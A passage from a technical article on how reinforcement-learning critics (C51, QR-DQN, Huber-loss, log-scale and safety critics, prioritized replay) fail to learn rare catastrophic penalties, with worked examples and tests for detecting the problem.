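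The tolerance makes rare catastrophes even easier to miss. The reference code adjusts λ based on the average of 1 - Z over a batch. If the ordinary targets fit and fewer than 0.5% of all targets are catastrophes, this average stays below 0.005 in a typical batch. The code then lowers λ, even though it is excluding every catastrophe.

Moving the floor from -10 to -1000 would change all the critic's estimates at once, because the network assigns probabilities to numbered bins, not to fixed returns. With the ceiling at 10, an estimate of 5 lies three quarters of the way up the old range, so it would become about -243 in the new one. The critic would have to relearn its ordinary values before the agent could rely on them again.

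A designer could instead fix V_min from the reward specification and let DySEL learn only V_max. This would achieve little with the current version of DySEL, because the width term depends only on whichever limit is larger in magnitude. With V_min at -1000, V_max could rise to 1000 without increasing that term. The researchers noticed that the learned ranges were almost symmetric and suggested penalising each end separately. Until someone tests this, a designer who knows the worst return has little reason to let the critic learn V_min.

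## Critics that do not need a fixed, evenly spaced range

Categorical critics such as C51 fix a set of returns and learn the probability of each. QR-DQN, which Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so the designer doesn't have to choose a lowest return and no penalty is out of range. However, QR-DQN can miss an outcome that is too rare.

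### Quantiles and rare outcomes

QR-DQN outputs N numbers for each action and gives each a probability of 1/N. The action's value is their average. The i-th number estimates the quantile at level

τ_i = (2i - 1)/(2N)

which is the return that a fraction τ_i of all outcomes fall below. For N = 200, the setting for the Atari experiments, the lowest levels are 0.0025, 0.0075 and 0.0125. In the two-action example, the worst 1% of outcomes are catastrophes. The two quantiles below that level therefore settle at -1000 and the other 198 at +1, and their average is the correct -9.01.

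With 32 quantiles the lowest level is 1/64, or about 0.016. Every quantile then settles at +1, and so does the average. Neither more training nor a larger penalty changes this, because the critic in effect rounds the probability of the catastrophe to the nearest multiple of 1/N:

| Quantiles | Lowest level | Quantiles at -1000 | Probability learned | Estimate for the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
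| 32 | 0.0156 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 51 | 0.0098 | 1 | 1.96% | -18.6 |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 1 | 1% | -9.01 |
| 149 | 0.0034 | 1 | 0.67% | -5.7 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 2 | 1% | -9.01 |

The results for 100 and 200 quantiles are exact only because the numbers happen to be round. If the catastrophe's probability were 0.002, the true mean would be -1.002, but 200 quantiles would give +1. To register a catastrophe of probability p, the critic needs more than 1/(2p) quantiles. That means more than 500 for a risk of one in a thousand and more than 500,000 for one in a million.

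Rounding does more damage when a small risk recurs. Suppose each step of a 100-step corridor has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, for a total risk of 9.5%. At the last step, a critic with 200 quantiles rounds 0.1% down to zero. The step before bootstraps from that result, so its target contains only its own 0.1%, which the critic also rounds down. This repeats at every earlier step, so the critic estimates zero risk at the entrance. A scalar critic with squared loss would add the risks up correctly. Targets that include several steps of real rewards before bootstrapping reduce the problem, because the risks of those steps add up before the rounding.

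Dabney and colleagues note that more quantiles help the critic distinguish low-probability events. They tried 10, 50, 100 and 200 on five Atari games and chose 200. Over 57 games, QR-DQN's median score was 211% of a human baseline, compared with 178% for C51. But their direct check that the method learns the right distribution used 32 quantiles in a gridworld whose only reward was +1 at the goal, so it did not test whether the method captures rare losses.

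### The quantile Huber loss and its speed limit

To learn the quantile at level τ, the critic compares its estimate θ with each outcome y:

θ ← θ + ατ if y is above θ

θ ← θ - α(1 - τ) if y is below θ

The quantile estimate θ stops moving on average when a fraction τ of outcomes lie below it. The size of the error doesn't affect the size of each update, so a penalty of -1000 moves θ no further than an outcome just below θ does. The penalty's size does affect where θ stops, and averaging the quantiles then recovers the mean.

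Dabney and colleagues suspected that steps of constant size near the solution could hurt a neural network, so they also tried the quantile Huber loss. It multiplies an ordinary Huber loss, with threshold κ, by τ when the outcome is above the estimate and by 1 - τ when it is below. At κ = 1, the median Atari score was 211%, compared with 199% for the plain quantile loss.

With a single quantile, at level 0.5, this is just half the ordinary Huber loss, which puts the risky action at +0.99. With 200 quantiles and κ = 1, the fixed point is -9.04, so the bias almost disappears. The delay doesn't. While an estimate lies well between the two outcomes, one update changes it on average by

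ακ(τ - p)

At α = 0.1 and κ = 1, the lowest quantile falls by 0.00075 per update and the second-lowest by 0.00025, so the second-lowest needs about four million updates to reach -1000. The agent's preference changes sooner, when these two quantiles have fallen far enough to outweigh the other 198, but this still takes about 190,000 updates on the risky action, about 1,900 of which involve a catastrophe.

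A penalty that is certain to occur is also slow to learn, because each update lowers the quantile at level τ by only α(1 - τ)κ. The critic's average reaches -750 after about 20,000 updates, but the highest quantiles fall much more slowly, so the average takes 3.2 million updates to come within 1 of -1000. The ordinary Huber loss with c = 1 needed 9,990 updates to get that close.

Raising κ speeds up learning but shifts the fixed point downwards. At κ = 100, the second quantile needs fewer than 40,000 updates, and the average settles at about -12. Once κ exceeds 1,001, no error reaches the threshold, and the average settles at about -36. The loss is then an asymmetric squared error, so its solutions are no longer quantiles and their average is no longer the mean. In this example, raising the threshold makes a quantile critic too pessimistic, although it makes an ordinary Huber critic more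 accurate. Shrinking the rewards has the same effect as raising κ.

### More quantiles, or a fitted tail

Adding quantiles lets the critic register rarer outcomes, but each extreme quantile then rests on less data. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that more quantiles push the outermost levels closer to 0 and 1, where a low density of outcomes can amplify the estimation error. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, give the standard formula for large samples. The variance of a quantile estimated from n outcomes is about

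τ(1 - τ)/(n f²)

where f is the density of outcomes at that quantile. Suppose catastrophes have a total probability of 1% and cost anything from 500 to 1,500, with every amount equally likely. The density there is 0.00001. After 10,000 outcomes, about 100 of them catastrophes, the estimate of the 0.5% quantile still has a standard deviation of about 71.

One remedy is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for values beyond a high threshold, to the worst returns, then sample from the fitted tail when forming targets. *EX-DRL* (2024) uses the same kind of tail to hedge against heavy losses without increasing the number of quantiles.

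A fitted tail makes sense when losses vary continuously in size, so that moderate losses give some information about extreme ones. A designer's penalty is usually a single number far from the ordinary returns, so a smooth curve fitted to those returns would not predict it. Somavaji NS and colleagues also fit the tail to samples from the critic's own quantiles, so the fit will miss any catastrophe that the quantiles have missed.

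### Risk-averse grasping with Quantile QT-Opt

A distribution of returns also lets the agent act on something other than the mean. In 2019, Bodnar and colleagues replaced QT-Opt's scalar critic with quantile critics and trained them on 559,642 grasping episodes recorded on real robots. One version had 100 fixed quantiles. The other could estimate the quantile at any level, and it averaged its estimates at 32 randomly drawn levels. They made this second version cautious by drawing low levels more often.

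Each policy then attempted 210 grasps on real robots. The scalar critic succeeded 70.0% of the time, the two quantile critics 79.5% and 82.0% when they used the plain average, and the best cautious policy 87.6%. The three cautious policies together broke one gripper finger, the three that used the average broke eight, and a single risk-seeking policy broke four. The researchers acknowledge that these counts are too small to be statistically significant. One cautious policy learned to drop a badly held object and grasp it again. With paper cup sleeves, however, the robots often kept searching for a better position without attempting a grasp.

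The rewards were the same as in QT-Opt except for a smaller penalty per step, and there was no penalty for breaking a finger. Caution about failed grasps apparently also made the robots gentler. The results support cautious use of a return distribution, but they are not evidence about learning a penalty of -1000.

Random levels would be unreliable in the two-action example even if the critic had learned every quantile perfectly. In 72% of evaluations, none of the 32 levels is below 0.01, so the risky action appears to be worth +1. The estimate is correct only on average over many draws. Drawing levels only from the worst 40% of outcomes, as one of the cautious policies did, still misses the catastrophe in 44% of evaluations.

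### Averaging on a logarithmic scale

A logarithmic scale makes a huge range manageable by compressing large values. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use one in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined experience. They wanted to avoid both the instability of squared loss on large targets and the slow learning of the Huber loss. Their transform also works for negative numbers:

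symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

It turns -1000 into -6.91 and +1 into 0.69. The inverse function, symexp, converts values back.

The simplest way to use this transform is to train a scalar critic on symlog(y) with squared loss and apply symexp to its output. This works very well when the penalty is certain. At a step size of 0.1, the critic comes within 1 of -1000 after 84 updates, nearly as fast as with ordinary squared loss, and its error on the symlog scale never exceeds 6.91.

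For a rare penalty it fails, because the critic learns the average of the logarithms:

0.99 × 0.693 + 0.01 × (-6.909) = 0.617

symexp(0.617) = +0.85

The result is close to the ordinary reward, so the critic ranks the risky action above the safe one. Raising the penalty hardly helps, because the average logarithm becomes negative only when L exceeds 2⁹⁹ - 1, or about 6 × 10²⁹. With a penalty of 1,000, the agent would accept any risk below 9.1% for a gain of 1, although the correct cut-off is about 0.1%.

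Hafner and colleagues therefore use a different method for quantities that may be random, such as rewards and returns. The critic outputs probabilities for bins at fixed returns, spaced closely near zero and increasingly far apart towards the ends. The program splits each target between the two nearest bins according to its distance from each on the original scale. The estimate is the average of the bins' returns, weighted by their probabilities, also on the original scale. Splitting preserves the mean, so the critic's fixed point in the two-action example is -9.01. As in C51, the gradient stays small however large the penalty is.

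These bins run from symexp(-20) to symexp(20), or about ±485 million. With 255 bins, the spacing near zero is 0.17, and 44 bins reach from just below zero to beyond -1000. An evenly spaced grid with a spacing of 0.17 would need about 5,900 bins to cover the same range.

Small errors in the probabilities of the outermost bins cause large errors in the estimate. An untrained critic gives every bin nearly the same probability, but if the highest bin's probability were 1% larger than the lowest bin's, the difference would add about 19,000 to the estimate. Hafner and colleagues found that random initial weights could cause large predictions that delayed learning, so they set the output weights to zero at the start. All bins then have equal probability and the estimate is exactly zero.

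A designer who knows the worst return can leave out the extreme bins. About 60 logarithmically spaced bins cover the range from just below -1000 to just above 10 with the same spacing near zero. Small errors in the probability assigned to -1000 still matter, as they do with evenly spaced bins.

### MuZero, TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3

Well-known programs differ in the order of these operations. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which plans with a learned model. For Atari games its value network uses a square root rather than a logarithm:

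h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) - 1) + 0.001x

The paper prints the last term inside the brackets, which gives it the wrong sign for negative returns. For tasks with penalties, the term belongs outside the brackets. The network has 601 bins, one at each whole number from -300 to 300 on this scale, covering returns from about -58,700 to 58,700.

MuZero averages the bins first and then inverts h, which gives +0.20 in the two-action example. The square root compresses less than the logarithm, so a larger penalty can still correct the choice, but it has to exceed about 1,640, compared with 99 without the transform. The transform comes from *Observe and Look Further* (2018), which warns that in random environments the learned values may not converge to the transformed true values.

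*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains a planning agent for continuous control with 101 bins in a log-transformed space. The earlier version used squared loss and became unstable when rewards were large. The released code appears to average in the log space before converting back, which would give +0.85. One line of the decoding function determines this order, so a designer should check that line in the version they use.

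| Program | Scale | Where it averages the bins | Estimate for the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero, for Atari | square root | on the transformed scale | +0.20 |
| TD-MPC2 | logarithm | apparently on the transformed scale | +0.85 |
| DreamerV3 | logarithmically spaced bins | on the original scale | -9.01 |

TD-MPC2 also predicts rewards in this way, and its planner adds up three predicted rewards before it uses the critic. If the decoding order is as it appears, both the predicted rewards and the critic's value would make a rare immediate penalty look harmless. Hansen and colleagues report good results on 104 tasks, but those results don't test this because none of the tasks ends an episode early after a failure.

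Dreamer implementations differ in whether they apply symexp before or after averaging the bins, and a program's name doesn't show which order it uses. PyTorch's *SymExpTwoHot*, a library component modelled on DreamerV3, splits targets and averages predictions on the original scale. A small open-source project averages the bins first and then applies symexp, according to *Source code for world_models.utils.dreamer_utils*. The two versions give different results when the decoder receives a probability of 0.01 on the bins around -1000 and 0.99 on those around +1. A test with a single fixed target would not distinguish them, since both return -1000 for a certain -1000.

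### A separate critic for the probability of failure

A designer can train a second critic to estimate q(s, a), the probability that a catastrophe will follow an action, instead of including the penalty in the value estimate. The target is 1 if a catastrophe happens at this step and 0 if the episode ends safely. Otherwise, it is q(s′, a′), the critic's own estimate for the next state and action. The true probabilities and the targets all lie between 0 and 1, so a sigmoid output covers the range needed. In the two-action example, the critic learns 0.01 for the risky action and 0 for the safe one.

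The agent can use this estimate to veto any action whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. In a single decision with a gain of g, a penalty of L has the same effect as a limit of g/(g + L), which is about 0.001 in the example. The limit lets the designer state the acceptable risk directly, without working out a penalty.

The two critics can also work together. If the ordinary critic learns from rewards without the penalty, it values the risky action at 0.99. Subtracting 1,000 times the estimated risk gives

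0.99 - 1000 × 0.01 = -9.01

This sum is exact if both critics use the same discount factor and evaluate the same policy, because every return is the sum of its ordinary rewards and its penalties. Neither network then has to output a very negative number or process an error of -1000.

Srinivasan and colleagues developed a safety critic of this kind in 2020, training it on one task and then using it to bar risky actions while the agent learned another. In Recovery RL, from about the same time, a second policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action is too high and steers the agent back to safety.

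*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies the idea to options, which are actions that last several steps. In one driving task, the agent had to avoid a military zone and, during school hours, the area around a school. With a critic trained in advance, the agent committed almost no violations. When the critic had to learn during the task, the agent committed 87% and 83% fewer violations in total than with two comparison methods. The critic gave high risk estimates to options that led into the forbidden areas, which shows that it detects obvious dangers, but not that it can distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%.

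*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a safety critic that outputs a signed number instead of a probability. The number's sign and size indicate whether the system will stay safe over a fixed number of steps. A filter then changes the agent's proposed action as little as possible to make it safe. Such a critic gives no warning of danger beyond those steps, and its output lacks a probability's natural limits of 0 and 1.

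Discounting also distorts probabilities. At γ = 0.99, a 1% risk of a catastrophe 100 steps away is estimated as 0.37%. If a critic instead estimates the probability of success, discounting makes it too cautious. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such estimates with the true probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and found that a correction factor made them much less conservative. In tasks where every episode ends, a designer can avoid the problem by not discounting the failure critic.

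### Accuracy at small probabilities

In the two-action example, an error of just 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1 can reduce the estimated risk from 1% to 0.1%. With a penalty of 1,000, that changes the estimated value of the risky action by 9 and removes almost the whole margin between the actions.

The choice of loss affects which mistakes a critic corrects. Suppose a network with limited capacity can correct only one of two mistakes. In one state it predicts a risk of 0.6 when the truth is 0.5, and in another it predicts 0.001 when the truth is 0.01. Under squared loss, the first mistake adds about 120 times as much loss as the second, so training favours correcting it, even though that state is clearly dangerous at either estimate. Under cross-entropy, it adds about 1.5 times as much. Cross-entropy also removes the sigmoid's slope from the gradient. At a risk of 1%, that slope is only 4%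 of its maximum.

No loss function can make up for missing data. If an action causes no failure in 3,000 tries, the designer can rule out a risk above 0.1% with about 95% confidence, but can't rule out much smaller risks. The critic needs about 9,900 outcomes to estimate a 1% risk with a standard error of a tenth of its value, and about 100 million to estimate a one-in-a-million risk with the same relative error.

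For the same amount of noise, a failure critic learns a rare risk no faster than an ordinary critic. With cross-entropy and a step size of 0.01, a failure critic with one adjustable number estimates a 1% risk with a standard deviation of about 7% of its value, and needs about 7,000 updates to halve an error. Multiplying that estimate by the penalty gives the same noise as an ordinary squared-loss critic with a step size of 0.0001, which learns equally slowly. The failure critic can learn without a limit that distorts the penalty, but it does not need fewer catastrophes to do so.

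Gradient clipping can still bias the critic. With a batch size of one and a clipping norm of 0.5, the critic learns a risk of about 0.5% instead of 1%. The designer can avoid this by setting the clipping norm above the largest resulting gradient, because the gradient at the critic's raw output never exceeds 1.

Training on extra copies of failures works better here than it does with a Huber loss. Suppose the risky action has a true risk of 0.01. If each failure appears 99 times in the training data and every other outcome appears once, the critic learns a risk of 0.5. Dividing the odds by 99 restores the correct value. The program has to make this correction before it uses the estimate in another target, or the inflated risk will spread to earlier states.

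A veto based on accurate risk estimates can still permit too much risk if the estimates are for behaviour that the agent will not follow. Suppose the critic estimates the risk of taking one action and then behaving as cautiously as possible, and the limit is slightly above 1%. The veto then allows the agent to take an action with a 1% risk at every step, and after 100 steps the probability of a catastrophe is 63%. To prevent this, the designer can train the critic on the behaviour that the agent will follow, including the veto, or set a risk budget for the whole episode and subtract each action's risk from it.

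## Testing what the critic has learned

A designer can detect most of these limits with a small test program, extra logging and a set of simulated episodes. The test program comes first because the designer already knows its correct answer.

### Training the critic on the two-action example

The first test trains the project's critic on the two-action example and compares its estimate for the risky action with the true mean of -9.01. The test must use the project's loss, optimizer, output layer, clipping and batch size. To keep exploration out of the test, the program can supply outcomes of both actions in fixed proportions instead of letting an agent choose.

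The batches should still be random. If each one contained exactly 99 ordinary outcomes and one catastrophe, their errors would cancel in the average before norm clipping could act, and a critic with a harmful clipping norm would pass the test. Random batches make the critic's estimate fluctuate, so the designer should average it over time. Under squared loss, an average over 10,000 outcomes of the risky action has a standard error of about 1.

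Ready-made tests are too easy to show whether a critic can learn very negative values. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* describes an environment that always gives a reward of 1, and attributes a failure there to the critic's loss. A critic with a Huber threshold of 1 or a range of ±10 passes, because the reward lies within both limits. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) includes a single-choice problem with fixed rewards of 0, 0.1 and 1, and a version with normally distributed noise. A critic trained with Huber loss also passes the noisy version, because symmetric noise leaves the loss's fixed point at the mean.

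The variant with a doomed state, where the penalty comes one step later, needs a separate run. The correct values there are -1000 for the doomed state and -8.91 for the risky action. A squashed critic with a range of ±10 can pass the original test but fail this one.

If the result is wrong, two more runs narrow down the cause. The first starts the estimate at -50 instead of 0. If it ends at the same wrong value as the original run, the limit has shifted the fixed point. If both estimates are still changing, the limit may only have slowed the critic. The second run replaces every sampled outcome of the risky action with the average target, -9.01. If the critic then learns -9.01, the limit acts on outcomes before averaging them, as a Huber loss or C51's clamp does. If it still settles above -9.01, its floor is too high.

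Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) used this kind of substitution more broadly in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*. On eight small problems, they compared three versions of Q-learning: one that calculates every target exactly, one that samples outcomes, and one that also stores the samples for reuse. Small networks ended well short of the best solution they could represent. A designer can check for this by replacing the network with a table. If the critic then passes a test it failed with the network, the fault is in the network or its training.

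The test takes little enough compute to repeat after every change to the code. *MDP Playground* (2019) reports that toy problems exposed a broken component in an implementation of Rainbow, an elaborate version of DQN, and that the same fault then showed up in more complex environments.

### Making the penalty ten times larger

The second test raises the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 and leaves everything else alone. The true mean of the risky action falls to -99.01. If the learned value hardly moves, a limit is at work:

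| Critic | Penalty of 1,000 | Penalty of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, no limit | -9.01 | -99.01 |
| Huber loss, c = 1 | +0.99 | +0.99 |
| Huber loss, c = 200 | -1.02 | -1.02 |
| Norm clipping, k = 10, batches of 32 | -2.79 | -2.79 |
| C51 or clipped targets, range ±10 | +0.89 | +0.89 |
| Squashed output, range ±10 | -9.01 | approaches -10 |
| Averaging on a logarithmic scale | +0.85 | +0.81 |
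| Averaging on MuZero's square-root scale | +0.20 | -1.8 |
| C51, range from -1000 to 10 | -9.01 | -9.01 |

The last critic also has a limit, but the limit does not affect its estimate at the real penalty of 1,000. Halving the penalty to 500 confirms this, because the estimate rises to -4.01, the correct value. The estimate of a Huber critic with c = 1 stays at +0.99 after the same change.

The test should change only the penalty and keep the other rewards fixed. Osband and colleagues test robustness to scale by multiplying all rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, which would hide the problem here. If every reward in the two-action example is ten times larger, the Huber critic's estimate rises from +0.99 to +9.99. The estimate grows about tenfold, as an accurate critic's would, even though the correct value is now -90.1.

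The test should also use the smallest catastrophe probability that matters in the real project. A critic trained with Adam, or one that learns quantiles, can pass at a probability of 0.01 but fail when catastrophes are much rarer.

### What to log during training

Once real training starts, the log should contain the lowest reward, the lowest target before any clipping and the lowest target that enters the loss. If the simulator returns -1000 but the stored reward is -1, the program clips or rescales rewards before they reach the critic. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends keeping rewards between -1 and 1. Dividing all rewards by 1,000 achieves that and preserves the penalty's size relative to other rewards, which clipping does not. If the stored reward is -1000 but the target in the loss is -10, the cause is the target clip or the critic's range.

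The critic's lowest prediction shows how it approaches a penalty that is certain. Under squared loss, this prediction drops quickly at first and then levels off. If it instead drops by the same amount every thousand updates, that suggests a cap on the size of each update, from the Huber loss, norm clipping or Adam. If it stops at the same number in many different states, that suggests a floor on the predictions.

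For a Huber critic, the log should record the share of errors beyond the threshold separately for catastrophes and ordinary outcomes, because the overall share is misleading. At the wrong fixed point of +0.99, only 1% of the risky action's errors exceed c = 1, but that 1% includes every catastrophe. At the correct value of -9.01, all the errors would exceed the threshold.

The log should also record clip rates separately for batches with and without a catastrophe. The overall rate can be moderate even when the program clips every batch with a catastrophe and no others, as happens in the two-action example once a critic with k = 10 and batches of 32 has settled. For each group, the log should include the average factor by which clipping shortens the gradient. If the two factors are equal, clipping slows the critic without shifting its fixed point, and the shift grows as the factors move further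 apart.

For a categorical critic, the quantity to monitor is the probability on the lowest atom in dangerous states. If the floor is slightly below the worst possible return, this probability should be close to zero, and a steady 1% means that returns are being clamped to the floor. Code with the rounding error in C51's pseudocode would not reveal this clamping, because it discards the probability of a clamped return. The training code should therefore also check that each target's probabilities add up to 1.

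### Comparing predictions with returns near the catastrophe

The third test compares the critic's predictions with simulated returns. The designer saves states from shortly before recorded catastrophes, restarts the simulator from each state many times and averages the discounted returns. The agent must follow the policy that the critic evaluates. For DQN, this means taking the action under test first and then the action with the highest predicted value at each step, with no random exploration.

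The most useful comparison is between a state where the catastrophe is already certain and the risky choice just before it. For the variant with a doomed state, the results would be:

| Doomed state | Risky action | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| -1000 | -8.9 | no harmful limit |
| -1000 | +0.99 | Huber loss with c = 1 |
| -1000 | about -2.8 | norm clipping |
| -1000 | +0.85 | averaging on a logarithmic scale |
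| -1000 | +1 | too few quantiles, or no catastrophe in the data |
| -10 | +0.89 | a floor at -10 |
| still falling | above -8.9 | a cap on the step size |

One simulated episode is enough to check the doomed state, because its outcome never varies. The risky action needs about 10,000 episodes for a standard error of 1. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) describes the general problem that simulations reach the rare event too seldom for a reliable estimate. Importance sampling addresses this by making the event more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. If the catastrophe occurs in half the simulated episodes, the designer multiplies each catastrophic return by 0.01/0.5 and each ordinary one by 0.99/0.5. The average is still -9.01, but about 120 episodes give the same standard error.

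This is simple only if the designer controls the probability directly. In a complicated simulator, the catastrophe may depend on a long series of disturbances, such as other drivers' movements. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) treats such disturbances as the actions of an adversary that seeks failures. The correction then doesn't require the simulator's transition probabilities, because they cancel out.

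### Telling a limit from too little data

A critic may value the risky action at +1 because something limits the values it can learn, or because it trained on no catastrophes. The designer can distinguish these cases by comparing the true mean, the average target in the stored data and the critic's estimate. Any gap between the true mean and the stored average comes from the data, while any gap between the stored average and the estimate comes from the critic or from how the program samples the data. When the targets depend on next states, the designer should calculate the stored average from complete returns, because the critic's own targets may already contain the error.

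As an agent improves, catastrophes can disappear from its stored data. In one run by Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, on their problem with a rare reward of 100, the agent's memory held 5,000 outcomes. Of these, 4,953 came from the safe action and 47 from the risky one, and none of the 47 was the rare reward. With a probability of 0.01 per try, the rare reward would be absent from 47 tries 62% of the time.

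A simulator can supply more data. *FIRE* (2022), a method for managing computing tasks when servers may fail, makes rare failures more frequent in simulation and multiplies each TD error by a weight, the outcome's true probability divided by its simulated probability. This gives the critic more failures to learn from but does not remove a limit on what it can learn. If a Huber loss with c = 1 clips the error before the program applies the weight, the critic still settles at +0.99, because the weights correct only for how often each outcome occurs.

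### How prioritized replay confuses the test

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, instead proposed sampling transition i with probability

P(i) = |δ_i|^a / Σ |δ_j|^a

so that larger TD errors come up more often. The exponent a sets how strongly, and a = 0 gives uniform sampling. Each update also has a weight proportional to P(i)^(-b), which fully compensates for the uneven sampling at b = 1. Their usual setting is a = 0.6, with b rising from 0.4 to 1 during training. Added to DQN, the method beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

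Prioritized replay is attractive for learning about rare catastrophes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that uniform replay can bury rare events, such as a sudden loss of connection in a drone network, among ordinary transitions. But prioritized sampling also changes the value that the critic learns, as Schaul and colleagues acknowledged.

*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) shows that any uneven sampling scheme is equivalent, on average, to uniform sampling with a different loss. This is because sampling a transition twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its gradient. For example, the gradient of the absolute error has size 1 for every nonzero error δ. If the program samples transitions in proportion to |δ|, each transition's average contribution becomes proportional to |δ|, as it is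 under squared loss with uniform sampling.

More generally, suppose the loss is |δ|^τ/τ, so that τ = 2 is squared loss and τ = 1 absolute error. The gradient has size |δ|^(τ-1), the sampling multiplies its influence by |δ|^a, and the weights multiply it by |δ|^(-ab). The result is equivalent to uniform sampling with a loss proportional to

|δ|^(τ + a - ab)

With squared loss and b below 1, the power exceeds 2, and large errors count for more than they should. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 it is 2.36. The fixed points in the two-action example, for up-to-date priorities, are:

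| Replay | Squared loss | Huber loss, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or a = 0.6 and b = 1 | -9.01 | +0.99 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | -32.0 | +0.79 |
| a = 0.6, b = 0 | -52.6 | +0.25 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | -90.4 | -9.01 |

Under squared loss, prioritized replay makes the value too negative. At -32.0 the agent still makes the right choice here, but with these settings it would refuse a gain of 1 that carried a one in 12,000 risk of catastrophe, when it should accept that gain at any risk below about one in 1,000. In the extreme case of a = 1 and b = 0, prioritized replay with squared loss is equivalent to using a cubic loss. *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020) proves this equivalence separately and shows that the cubic loss reduces large errors faster, which helps explain why prioritized replay speeds up learning.

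With the Huber loss, the two distortions shift the critic's estimate in opposite directions and can cancel by accident. A critic with c = 190, a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 settles at about -9.0 and passes the first test. It fails the test with the tenfold penalty, because its estimate falls only to -17.5 instead of -99. The designer should therefore run both tests first with uniform replay and then again with prioritization. The second run has to include the whole schedule for b, since the fixed point moves as b rises.

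Two implementation details can change these numbers. Programs usually divide the weights by the largest one in the batch. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof point out that this makes b irrelevant when the batch size is one. Programs also update a transition's priority only when they replay it, so the priorities may be out of date.

The last entry in the table suggests sampling in proportion to |δ| with an absolute or Huber loss, which gives the correct mean with less noise. When the critic's estimate is -9.01, half the replayed outcomes of the risky action would be catastrophes and all steps would have the same size. The average update stays the same, but the standard deviation of a single step falls from 99.6 to 19.8. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that no other pairing of loss and sampling with the same average gradient has a lower variance.

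Their practical version, LAP, combines the Huber loss with a minimum priority of 1 and no weights. On a simulated humanoid, TD3, which is trained with squared loss, reached a final score of 6,438. Adding ordinary prioritized replay lowered the score to 5,629, while LAP raised it to 7,856. Uniform replay with the equivalent loss reached 8,266, so the benefit there apparently came from the changed loss. None of these experiments tested a rare penalty. In the two-action example, LAP's fixed point at a = 0.6 is +0.36, so LAP would be safe only if a were close to 1.

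*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) objects to prioritizing by TD error because large errors may persist after the critic has learned the mean. For example, when the critic correctly values the risky action at -9.01, every outcome still produces an error of at least 10. The paper's method bases priority on the ratio of reducible uncertainty to random noise, and it beat ordinary prioritized replay on Atari. However, this ratio could give low priority to a serious mistake about a rare catastrophe. If the critic values the risky action at +1, the squared error in its mean is about 100, but the variance of the outcomes is about 9,900, so the ratio is only about 0.01.

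### Replay experiments with rare losses

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof measured the distortion directly by comparing how often an outcome appears among the stored transitions for one state and action with how often prioritized replay selects it. In their problem with the rare reward, the risky action is worth 1 and the safe one 2. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the distortion that remained after weighting raised the risky action's average target by about 2.4, to about 3.4. The formula from Fujimoto and colleagues predicts 3.3. The agent took the worse action for most of training, although its loss was the squared error.

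Their correction, called SAMPLE, uses prioritized replay to choose a state and action, then trains on a random stored outcome of that pair. It still trains more often on surprising situations, but it samples each pair's outcomes in proportion to how often they were stored.

They also tested it on FrozenLake, a grid of 64 squares where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and -300 for falling into a hole. The agent moved as intended 99% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways. They calculated how far prioritized replay would shift the average target if the critic already had the optimal values, with a = 0.6 and no weights. For the worst affected choice on the agent's best routes, the shift was -50.4. When the rewards were 50 for the goal and -100 for a hole, it was -15.3. During training with b = 0.4, the average size of the shift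 was 9.6 before weighting and 3.6 after.

The comparison used Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and estimates that action's value with another. Near the end of training, the agent reached the goal in 86% of episodes with uniform replay, 62% with prioritized replay and 87% with SAMPLE. Raising b to 1 from the start removed most of the gap in average return between prioritized replay and SAMPLE. All these runs also clipped the gradient norm at 10, which probably weakened the holes' effect, so they don't isolate how replay affects the learning of a penalty of 300.

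A second experiment used the five MinAtar games. Whenever the agent earned a positive reward in training, the program subtracted 30 with probability 0.02 and otherwise added about 0.61, which left the average reward unchanged. The evaluation used the normal games. The table shows the average score over training:

| Game | Double DQN, normal | Double DQN, rare losses | Prioritized, normal | Prioritized, rare losses | SAMPLE, rare losses |
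|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 23.7 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 17.2 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
| Freeway | 53.0 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 32.6 | 26.7 | 34.0 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 83.4 | 73.9 | 67.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

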